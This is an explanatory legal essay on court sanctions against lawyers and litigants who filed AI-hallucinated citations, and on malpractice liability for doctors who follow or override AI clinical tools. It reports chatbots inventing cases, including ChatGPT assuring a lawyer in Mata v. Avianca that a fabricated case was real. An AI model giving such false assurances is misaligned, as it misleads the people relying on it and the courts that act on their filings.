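Courts apply an objective standard when they judge whether the signer of a filing checked it adequately. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld sanctions against a company that had wrongly accused a rival of copying its directories. The company had acted in good faith, but a judge's law clerk had disproved most of the accusation with an hour of telephone calls. A lawyer who honestly believes that a chatbot's cases are real is in the same position, because a reasonable lawyer would have checked and found that they did not exist. The standard is the same for a signer who has never heard of hallucinations.

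Some appeals courts, including the one that covers New York, also require bad faith when a judge starts the process without a motion from the other side, because the signer then doesn't get 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. This requirement mattered in the first well-known case.

### How the excuse of ignorance wore out

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief that cited seven nonexistent cases. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly came from a panel that included a real judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The judge's colleagues on that court pointed this out in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026).

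The lawyer told the New York court that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of them, Varghese, was real, and it had answered yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined him, the colleague who had signed the brief, and their firm a total of $5,000. Castel based the fine on bad faith rather than ignorance alone, because the two lawyers had avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements after the airline said it could not find the cases. He added that things would have looked quite different had they admitted the problem promptly, so an equally ignorant but more candid lawyer might have avoided a fine in 2023.

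In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose ethics opinions advise lawyers but do not bind them, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) summarises the opinion as saying that lawyers must understand what these tools can and cannot do, and must independently verify the output before relying on it. The amount of checking can vary with the tool and the task. The opinion builds on an older comment to the competence rule that tells lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. After the opinion, a lawyer who knew nothing about hallucinations knew less than lawyers normally do.

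English judges reached a similar position in June 2025, in Ayinde v Haringey and a second case heard with it. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute with a London council. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI research and filed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The Divisional Court held that freely available chatbots cannot do reliable legal research, and that lawyers who use them must check the results against authoritative sources. Whether a lawyer could be in contempt of court depended on what they actually knew. The judges thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start any, partly because she was so junior. The solicitor's conduct did not meet it, because he had not realised the cases were false. Both still had to answer to their professional regulators,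 because failing to make the checks they should have made was enough for that.

American judges were losing patience at the same time. In *In re Martin*, a Chicago bankruptcy case of July 2025, Judge Michael Slade wrote that any lawyer unaware of the danger of using generative AI for research "is living in a cloud", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Any Lawyer Unaware That [Generative AI Research] Is Playing with Fire* (2025). He ordered the lawyer and his firm to pay a total of $5,500. By October a Texas federal judge had called AI's pitfalls "well-established", according to Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025).

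An appeals court expressed the same impatience in *Fletcher*, decided on 18 February 2026. A lawyer had filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". She pointed to the number of news stories, training courses, articles and warnings from judges. The Pennsylvania judges had argued similarly in 1936 that every driver must know about worn tyres. The lawyer first said that she had used "publicly available versions of the cases". When the court asked which ones, she named several databases. The judges searched the databases' summaries and found none of the false quotations. They fined her $2,500 and said they would probably have fined her less if she had answered more frankly.

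Some appeals judges think publicity alone is not enough warning. In *McCarthy v. DEA*, also from 2026, the Third Circuit only reprimanded a lawyer for misleading and erroneous citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026). The majority chose this sanction because the court had never cautioned its own bar about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge thought no caution was needed. The majority was concerned with how heavily to punish someone without notice, and did not say that the lawyer had been right to trust the tool. That concern is fair, but it weakens with each published ruling because lawyers have more notice.

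In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), a set of appeals over a city's fireworks show. To award fees for bad faith, the judges had to find that the case was at least partly meritless, that the lawyers "knew or should have known" this, and that the lawyers had an improper motive. They wrote that any reasonable attorney should know a case is meritless when its only authority is imaginary. The two lawyers had refused to say how they checked their briefs and had called the show-cause order void because a clerk had signed it. Each had to pay $15,000, and together they owed the other side's full legal fees and double costs. The court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations (LawSites, *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026).

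In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled in *LNU v. Blanche*, an asylum appeal that cited two invented cases and included several false quotations. The lawyer whose name was on the brief called the invented cases typographical errors and offered to replace "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland*, and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. The replacements did not support his points. At the hearing, his colleague denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Law graduates who were not yet licensed had written the briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in them.

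The Ninth Circuit judges fined both lawyers and suspended them from practising before the court for six months, although their clients had won the appeal. They held that the lawyers had broken the rules whether or not anyone at the firm had used AI or knew that it made mistakes. They explained that the rules "are not violated at the point of research and drafting" but when the lawyer signs and files. Three years of rulings had made it harder and harder for lawyers to plead that they didn't know about hallucinations, and the court now said that this plea had never been relevant, except to whether the lawyers had been candid.

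### Ledoux v. Outliers

In the Washington case, a lawyer made the plea anyway. JoAnn Ledoux sued the maker of supplements sold to improve thinking. On 9 January 2026 Judge Cartwright excluded some of Ledoux's experts on procedural grounds, and mentioned in a footnote that at least one of their reports contained hallucinated citations. The show-cause order followed on 4 February.

The order described errors in five kinds of filing. The complaint depended on who counted as a manufacturer, and in it Ledoux's lawyer had quoted a definition of "manufacturer" from the state's product liability law that included words the law does not contain. She had attributed more than a dozen invented quotations to depositions and expert reports. One expert's report cited articles that did not exist or named the wrong author. Another expert's report repeated these mistakes, and the judge suspected that the lawyer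 had been too closely involved in writing both. When the lawyer corrected a motion, she replaced false quotations with real ones that meant something different. For example, she replaced a supposed statement that supplements are "uniquely prone" to a kind of chemical breakdown with a remark that amphetamines degrade over time.

A week later the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, as Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026) reported from a hearing. She later changed her account, apologised and said she had not understood how to use two well-known consumer AI tools. On 24 July the judge fined her $3,000. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), a post on the state bar's blog, gives the court's reasons. The lawyer admitted that she had not verified the citations. Her opponents had told her about the problem before the court did, but she had done little about it, and a "corrected" filing still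 contained some of the false citations they had pointed out. Judge Cartwright called her "blind trust" in the programs unfounded and cited the state bar's Advisory Opinion 202505, which requires lawyers who use technology to do so competently. The lawyer had to certify in every later filing in the case that she had checked each citation herself.

The lawyer's plea that she did not understand the tool failed because it admitted the breach, if competence includes understanding a tool before using it on a client's case. *Ledoux* is also a less pure test of constructive knowledge (what she should have known) than it may seem, because she actually knew the citations were false once the other side had shown her. The point about blind trust matters most for the filings she made before then.

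The client received the larger penalty. On 18 August Cartwright excluded another expert's report because its invented citations made his opinions unreliable under the federal rule on expert evidence. Without his testimony Ledoux could not prove her claims, and the judge dismissed them for good. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) adds that the experts had apparently not checked the citations either, and advises lawyers to talk to their experts about AI before submitting the reports. Experts do not sign briefs under Rule 11, but a judge can exclude their testimony, which may be worse for the party that needs it.

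### Partners, co-counsel and opponents

A lawyer who signs a brief that somebody else wrote is as responsible for it as one who wrote it. In Wadsworth v. Walmart, a February 2025 case in Wyoming, two lawyers argued that they had not drafted the motions. LawSites' *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) reports that the judge called the duty of inquiry "nondelegable" and compared them to people who sign a contract without reading it. The lawyers in *Lnu* said that their firm banned AI and required its brief writers to check citations. The Ninth Circuit called any such policy irrelevant, because the signature certified that the lawyer himself had reviewed the cases.

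Supervisors have a separate duty under the ethics rules to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's other lawyers follow those rules. In a New York case described by the New York State Bar Association, a junior lawyer admitted to practice in 2024 copied large parts of an AI-generated brief. Her supervisor said that he did not know how to use AI. The judge held that this made him incompetent too, fined each of them $1,000 and ordered the firm to pay $8,000. In December 2025 an Illinois judge ordered a firm to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000 over 14 misrepresented points of law, according to the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). Washington State Bar News' *What Washington Attorneys Need to Know Now* (2026) reports that a judge in Alabama considered the duty to verify greater for lawyers with high status in a firm. Some judges also try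 to improve a firm's practices. In May 2026 one in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and write clear procedures for her office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

When several lawyers sign a filing, judges divide the penalty by role. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated authorities had broken Rule 11. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that the lawyer who took responsibility paid $5,000, two colleagues $3,000 each, local counsel $1,000 and the fifth lawyer nothing. In an Oregon dispute over a winery, the judge found that local counsel had not meaningfully taken part in the case and ordered him to pay 15% of the other side's fees, more than $14,000. Even a lawyer who has not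 signed may be liable. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a judge sanctioned the second attorney named on a letter that only his colleague had signed.

Judges have begun to expect lawyers to check the citations in the other side's brief, even though lawyers certify nothing about that brief. In *Nuvola*, a lawyer admitted that he had not looked up his opponent's cases because he thought he had the winning argument. Judge Miller found this troubling and told lawyers on both sides to do a basic check of each other's citations. She did not sanction him, because he had cited nothing false himself. California judges have gone further and turned down requests from the side that missed false citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, which had not noticed them. In a dispute between former partners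 over their dog, a lawyer missed two invented cases and included them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. Her client could not complain about the error on appeal.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, calls the trend a slippery slope in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. He argues that the rules should not reach lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. He seems right about fines, since Rule 11 punishes lawyers for what they certify, and these lawyers never certified the faulty filings. The California rulings are easier to defend. The lawyer in the dog case submitted the fake cases herself, and a court may reasonably decline to award fees for opposition that missed the most obvious flaw in the brief. In a Mississippi dispute, both sides cited cases that AI had invented, and the judge removed all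 four lawyers in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

Judges can have the same problem. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after an intern or a clerk had used AI. Rule 11 does not apply to judges.

### Tools sold as reliable

AI tools built for legal research can hallucinate, as public chatbots do. Opinion 512 accepts that such a tool may need less checking if the lawyer has had good experience with it. But in *Wadsworth*, the firm's own AI platform invented eight cases (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In the New York case, the supervisor believed that his firm had recently bought an AI version of Westlaw. In response, the judge cited the 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools often hallucinate.

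The Ninth Circuit considered what sellers mean by "hallucination-free". The judges observed that if the term covers only invented cases, a tool that answered every question with a link to Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, would qualify. They adopted a wider definition that includes real cases cited for points they do not support. They thought these errors may do more harm in the long run because a lawyer has to read the case closely to find them. So the lower error rate of a specialist tool may make it reasonable to rely on it for a reading list or a first draft, but it does not reduce the number of cases the signer must read.

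Checking that a case exists is quick. Judge Miller noted that printed citation services date from 1873 and that Westlaw now has software that lists the authorities in an uploaded brief. She found the fakes in *Nuvola* by looking up the cases and reading them.

### People without lawyers

Rule 11 covers unrepresented parties as well as attorneys. When the drafters extended it to people without lawyers in 1983, they explained that the standard was the same but that judges could allow for such litigants' special circumstances. In practice, this has let judges excuse, warn or punish them.

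In December 2023, an English tax tribunal excused Felicity Harber, who represented herself in an appeal against a penalty and relied on nine decisions that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false and did not know how to check them on a public website. It dismissed her appeal on other grounds but did not penalise her for the citations. An American court, in In re Giga Watt, likewise refused to sanction someone who had cited cases that AI had made up, partly because that person had no lawyer. The ruling is in the law firm Ropes & Gray's list of court orders on AI.

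The same list includes a warning that Judge Cartwright gave nine months before she fined the lawyer in *Ledoux*. A woman representing herself had cited a real case for something it did not say. Cartwright told her that she could use AI but had to comply with Rule 11 and avoid citing authority that does not exist. The difference in status may partly explain why Cartwright warned the woman and fined the lawyer, but the lawyer had also filed dozens of errors, while the woman had misdescribed one case.

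Other judges have punished laypeople much as they would lawyers. In Kruse v. Karlen (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's costs after he cited 22 fabricated cases. He blamed a consultant he had hired online. A federal judge in Mississippi ordered a self-represented man to pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. In 2026 a New York appeals court held, in a child custody case, that filing an unverified AI brief with false information is frivolous conduct that warrants a sanction even when the offender has no lawyer. The California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that in August a California court ordered a married couple to pay their opponents' fees on appeal.

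In these rulings, the judges assume that laypeople know at least that a citation should refer to something real, and that anyone who asks a court to act on a case should have looked at it. They do not assume that laypeople know how a language model works. That seems fair for invented cases, because anyone can search many decisions on free websites such as Google Scholar and CourtListener. It is harder to defend when a chatbot has misdescribed a real case, because lawyers train for years to judge whether a decision supports an argument. Courts would do well to be strict with laypeople about checking that a case exists and more lenient about checking that it supports their argument, but the rulings so far have not made that distinction clearly.

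A warning removes most of the leniency, because someone who has received an order like Cartwright's has actual knowledge of the system's limits, regardless of what the chatbot's disclaimer had said.

Judges make no allowance for lawyers who represent themselves. One who appealed her own discrimination case against an airline paid $1,000 and was reported to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Clients with lawyers can also be liable if they help generate fake citations. In the Oregon winery case, the evidence suggested that one of the plaintiffs, whom the judge described as a "serial self-represented litigator", had done so. The judge therefore dismissed the claims as well as fining the lead lawyer $15,500, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*.

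### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. On 18 February 2026 it held 239 American cases involving lawyers. By 8 June it held more than 1,000 American cases of all kinds. The UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, well over twice the previous year's pace. The public tracker mentioned earlier has the highest count, with 2,203 court matters.

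Going by these counts, the problem is common and courts are recording more of it. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, observes that *Mata* was supposed to deter other lawyers but did not. The gap between 239 and more than 1,000 suggests that most of the people caught are not lawyers, although the two counts are nearly four months apart.

The counts of recorded cases are much weaker evidence of how often lawyers file false citations, because a case is counted only if someone notices the error and a judge writes about it. Opponents now have good reason to look for errors, and judges have learned what to look for, so some of the growth must come from better detection. More lawyers also use AI each year. Federal trial courts receive roughly 300,000 civil cases a year, most of them with many filings, so the recorded cases are a tiny share, and nobody knows how many errors have gone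 unnoticed. The Sixth Circuit concluded from the continuing stream of cases that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", but the counts cannot establish that, because the rate of false citations per brief might be falling while the total rises.

### Whether any of this is about AI

One could object that these sanctions punish ordinary carelessness. Long before chatbots existed, lawyers broke the same rules by filing briefs full of cases they had not read. On this view, discussing what a lawyer should know about AI adds nothing.

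Existing rules already largely require lawyers to check AI output, as the Ninth Circuit said in *Lnu*. The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion when it considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments said that existing rules already covered this, and the court dropped the proposal. New York's new rule, in force since 1 June 2026, allows AI in court papers without disclosure and offers judges a model rule that restates the duty to check. A federal district in Texas does require disclosure, and in 2025 a judge there sanctioned a Dallas lawyer for not disclosing AI use, even though the case involved no fake citations. Disclosure can help judges decide which filings to examine more closely, but the filings still have to be checked.

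The objection does not account for how much riskier it has become to cite a case without reading it. A lawyer who copied a citation from a colleague's brief without reading the case also breached the duty to check, but the case almost always existed and usually said something close to what the colleague claimed. A chatbot's citations are much less reliable, so checking now catches many more errors than it used to.

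What lawyers know about AI also affects how judges treat them after an error comes out. The duty of candour forbids statements that a lawyer actually knows are false, but a judge may infer that knowledge from the circumstances. In *Lnu* the judges inferred that the lawyers had not believed their own story about typing errors. In 2022 a lawyer who found a strange citation in a junior's draft might sincerely have blamed a typing error. Now that every lawyer is presumed to have heard of hallucinations, few judges will believe that explanation. Telling the court and the other side at once is safest. In 2025 an Oregon firm that had filed two AI-generated citations promptly disclosed them and took its own corrective steps, and the judge was satisfied.

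## Doctors who follow or override an AI system

Doctors often cannot check an AI tool's advice the way a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation, because the truth about a patient may emerge only months later. Courts also do not consider what a doctor should have known about a tool until a patient has been harmed.

### What a competent colleague would have known

Malpractice law compares doctors with their peers. Jurors seldom know what competent doctors do, so in an American trial each side usually calls its own medical experts and the jury decides whom to believe. In Germany, the court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They add that courts in both countries now look less at what doctors customarily do and more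 at what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances.

In negligence claims against doctors, English judges start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital had given without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords explained that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge may reject a common practice that its defenders cannot justify. Where responsible doctors disagree about an AI tool, *Bolam* should protect doctors whether or not they use it, as long as there are sound reasons for their choice.

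Both tests depend on what the profession knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients became paralysed after spinal anaesthetics. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, because in 1947 anaesthetists did not know that this could happen. A doctor who did the same after the danger became known could not have used this defence. Knowledge of how AI tools fail will probably spread through the profession in the same way.

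Doctors do not need to understand how a neural network works. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that clinicians cannot reasonably judge the design or statistical validity of these systems on their own. She would let them rely on bodies that can, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the English health service. English judges already treat NICE guidance as evidence of responsible practice and expect doctors who depart from it to explain why. But doctors can, without technical training, find out what a tool is for and which patients its makers tested it on, and ask how often its positive and negative results are wrong.

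### Four combinations of advice and decision

Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug. The doctor can follow the advice or override it, and the advice may turn out to be right or wrong.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | The decision causes no injury, so there is normally no claim | Liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error or checked further |
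| The doctor overrides it | Liable if a competent doctor would not have overridden it for those reasons | The decision causes no injury, so there is normally no claim |

A doctor who follows correct advice usually injures nobody, even if they accept it without thinking. The patient may still have a complaint about consent if the doctor never mentioned a known side effect and it occurs. Berz adds that doctors who know a tool works less well for a group the patient belongs to may have to tell the patient.

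When a doctor follows wrong advice from an AI system, the legal outcome depends on whether there were signs of the error. Berz imagines a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour, so the doctor orders no further tests. She thinks the doctor has probably acted reasonably if a body like NICE has endorsed the tool and the doctor used it for its intended purpose. That defence is weaker if the tool's makers never tested it on patients like this one, if its instructions call for a second test, or if the patient's symptoms suggest a tumour. If the illness is serious and the tool gives no reason the doctor can understand, Berz would expect the doctor to investigate further.

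Nicholson Price and two colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who departs from it on an AI system's personalised recommendation takes on extra legal risk. On this view, the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do, which wastes much of its value.

When a doctor overrides correct advice, the patient's lawyer has a record that the doctor was shown the right answer. This does not prove negligence, because the tool may give many false alarms and the doctor may have had good grounds to think this was one. But in the Restatement's terms, the advice can give the doctor reason to know of a danger that a colleague without the tool would have missed without being at fault. The doctor then needs to explain why they rejected the advice. Berz would require an explanation only if the use of the tool was lawful and suitable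 for the patient, a professional body had endorsed it, and the doctor could see in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

A doctor who overrides wrong advice from an AI system protects the patient, and usually nobody sues. Courts therefore see the overrides that went badly and almost none that went well. A hospital that records both kinds can show a court how often its doctors were right to override the system.

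In an individual case, English judges may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. Berz expects them to apply this to hospitals that use opaque tools and do not record what the tool recommended or how the doctor weighed it. The EU AI Act also requires deployers (organisations or people using an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal use) to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

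### The shortage of rulings

No reported American or English decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether a doctor was negligent in following or overriding a machine-learning tool. Tacconelli and colleagues studied invented cases partly because real ones are scarce. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach trial take years.

Earlier technologies also took time to reach the courts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review article, cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after doctors began using it, the first over CT scans after eight years and the first over MRI after four. Published judgments come later than the filings counted here.

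Rulings on older clinical software are the nearest guide to how courts may treat doctors who use AI. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed them in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) and found only about fifty rulings on physical injuries linked to software. When the doctor had relied on the software's advice, courts mostly treated the claim as ordinary malpractice and asked whether the doctor should have independently reached a different decision.

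The Illinois Supreme Court considered something close to an override in *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002). A pharmacy sold a woman a painkiller although its computer listed her drug allergies, and she had a severe reaction. The system was designed to block such a prescription until a pharmacist overrode the warning. The court held that a pharmacy that knows of both the allergy and the danger must tell the patient or the doctor, since this takes little more than a telephone call. A warning based on a recorded allergy is much more certain than a flag on a scan, so the case supports a duty to respond to an AI alert more clearly than a duty to obey it.

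The error can also be in the software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and his family argued that the hospital's ordering software had changed a request for continuous oxygen monitoring into an order for less than that. A federal appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to proceed. The doctor had chosen the right treatment, and the dispute was over whether the screen clearly showed what the software would do with the order.

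### Warnings that go to the doctor

Makers of prescription drugs and devices generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient. American courts call this the learned intermediary doctrine, a phrase from a 1966 federal appeals decision, *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*. The doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks, while a patient may not understand a technical warning. If the maker warned the doctor adequately, a patient who never saw the warning normally cannot sue the maker for failing to warn. If the warning was inadequate, the patient must usually still show that a better one would have changed what the doctor did.

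The doctrine therefore gives doctors a great deal of constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge the law assumes they have. American rules require a prescription device's labelling to state its purposes, hazards and side effects for the practitioner. A court will probably expect a radiologist to know that a tool's labelling covers only adults, even if the radiologist has never read it. Doctors may use a device outside its labelling if they have a medical reason, but the fact that the software accepted the scan doesn't count as one.

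The learned intermediary doctrine fits AI tools less well than drugs. A doctor chooses a drug and can look up its label, but a hospital often buys an AI tool and builds it into the doctors' screens, so the maker's documents may go to a purchasing department and never reach the person reading the scan. The tool may also change with an update. Because the doctrine assumes that the doctor is informed, a maker should have trouble relying on it if the doctors never received the warning or if the warning said only that the tool can make mistakes. The doctrine also has little to do with chatbots that patients use by themselves, because no doctor stands between the maker and the patient.

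In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The two requests conflict somewhat, because disclosure would make it fairer to hold the companies responsible but would also remove a doctor's best excuse for not knowing how often a tool is wrong.

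### What regulators expect doctors and hospitals to find out

American law classifies clinical software partly by whether the doctor can check its recommendations. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support the professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026.

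To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that makers tell doctors what the software is for and which patients it suits. Makers should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it and what data they used, so that doctors can judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. The software should show the information it has about the individual patient and point out anything missing or unexpected. The guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the condition in other ways.

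The FDA does not think doctors can review recommendations in an emergency, because it expects automation bias to grow when there is little time. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can therefore avoid regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is still regulated as a device. The FDA's only citation for the effect of time pressure is a 2004 conference paper. The law firm Covington objects in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not said which decisions count as time-critical.

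Either the FDA or the doctor using the software must be able to assess it. A doctor who follows unregulated software without looking at its reasons has skipped the step that justified leaving it unregulated. That would be hard to defend if the software listed guidelines the doctor could have opened. What counts as a review is less clear when a language model produces the recommendation. The doctor can read the sources it cites, but the model's written explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

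The FDA always considers software that analyses scans a medical device, even if the radiologist can see the image. Its users depend on the labelling for error rates. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that the labelling for AI devices describe their performance and known limitations.

Doctors may get less information from other software. Since 2024, developers of certified health records systems have had to provide details about predictive tools on what officials call an AI model card. ONC, the federal office that certifies the systems, proposed dropping the cards entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) opposed this in a letter, comparing the cards to a nutrition label. ONC has since issued a final rule that cuts certification requirements, so doctors may not have a card to read.

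Hospitals have a duty of their own under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation, published in the eCFR (the online federal code), covers "patient care decision support tools", from AI systems to paper flowcharts. Hospitals, clinics and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The duty to identify these tools took effect in May 2025 and is ongoing.

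The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) comes close to a written test of constructive knowledge, or what a hospital should have known. Officials said they would consider what information was available when the hospital used the tool, whether the developer had warned the hospital, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. They would expect more of a large hospital than of a small practice. One example is an equation for kidney function that adjusts for race and has led to fewer referrals of Black patients to specialists. Because researchers have published this problem, a hospital that keeps using the equation must take steps to prevent it.

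The duty to search for risky tools covers only those that use inputs such as race or age. Other tools can also work badly for one group, and the general ban on discrimination covers those. Enforcement is also uncertain because, as the American College of Radiology noted in 2025, reorganisation and changing priorities had made the department's intentions unclear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation concerning the definition of sex discrimination, but the rule on tools is still in the code.

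State medical boards, which license doctors, can discipline a doctor even if no patient was harmed. In April 2024 their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, published advice on AI. The Federation expects doctors who follow an AI recommendation to be able to explain why, and warns that following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care, however well the patient does. It also says that doctors who depart from a recommendation should write down their reasons. A board could therefore discipline a doctor for blindly following correct advice, even though that is the situation least likely to lead to a lawsuit.

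### How mock jurors assign blame

Because there are so few rulings, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports the share who sided against the radiologist.

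| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, participants blamed the radiologist more when an AI had found the abnormality, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. When the AI also missed it, they did not clearly blame the radiologist less unless they learned how rarely the AI's negative results were wrong. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms reduced the blame a lot in the brain case. The drop in the cancer case, from 78.7% to 73.1%, is too small to mean much with roughly 130 people in each group.

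The effect of the false discovery rate is odd under Hand's formula. Even if half of the tool's positive results are wrong, a positive result means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Participants who weren't told the rate may have assumed that the tool was nearly always right, which would explain why those told it was 50% gave a lower estimate of what the radiologist should have known. A patient's lawyer could present the same 50% as an alarming chance of a bleed.

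In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team tested whether the order of work matters. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged in a patient with a possible stroke. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had breached their duty in the single-reading version, compared with 53% in the double-reading version.

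The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, although the participants were different. Reading first without AI seems to persuade people that the radiologist used independent judgment. But it takes more time, and hospitals often buy these tools to save time.

Baird worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because being wrong costs them too much, leaving patients with needless tests. A little algebra shows how this could happen. Let *p* be the chance, as the doctor sees it, that the advice is right. Let *f* be the chance that a jury blames the doctor for following advice that proves wrong, and *o* the chance that it blames the doctor for overriding advice that proves right. If both mistakes do equal harm, a doctor concerned only with lawsuits will follow the advice when *p* × *o* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, which means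 when

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *o*).

If juries treated both mistakes alike, the threshold would be 50%, and the doctor would do what is best for the patient. With the brain-bleed figures, 50% for *f* and 72.9% for *o*, the threshold falls to about 41%. The doctor would then have a legal reason to follow advice they thought more likely wrong than right. These figures are only illustrative, because following a false alarm and missing a bleed harm patients in different ways. But doctors are starting to hear about the legal risk of overriding AI from the press. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree with AI.

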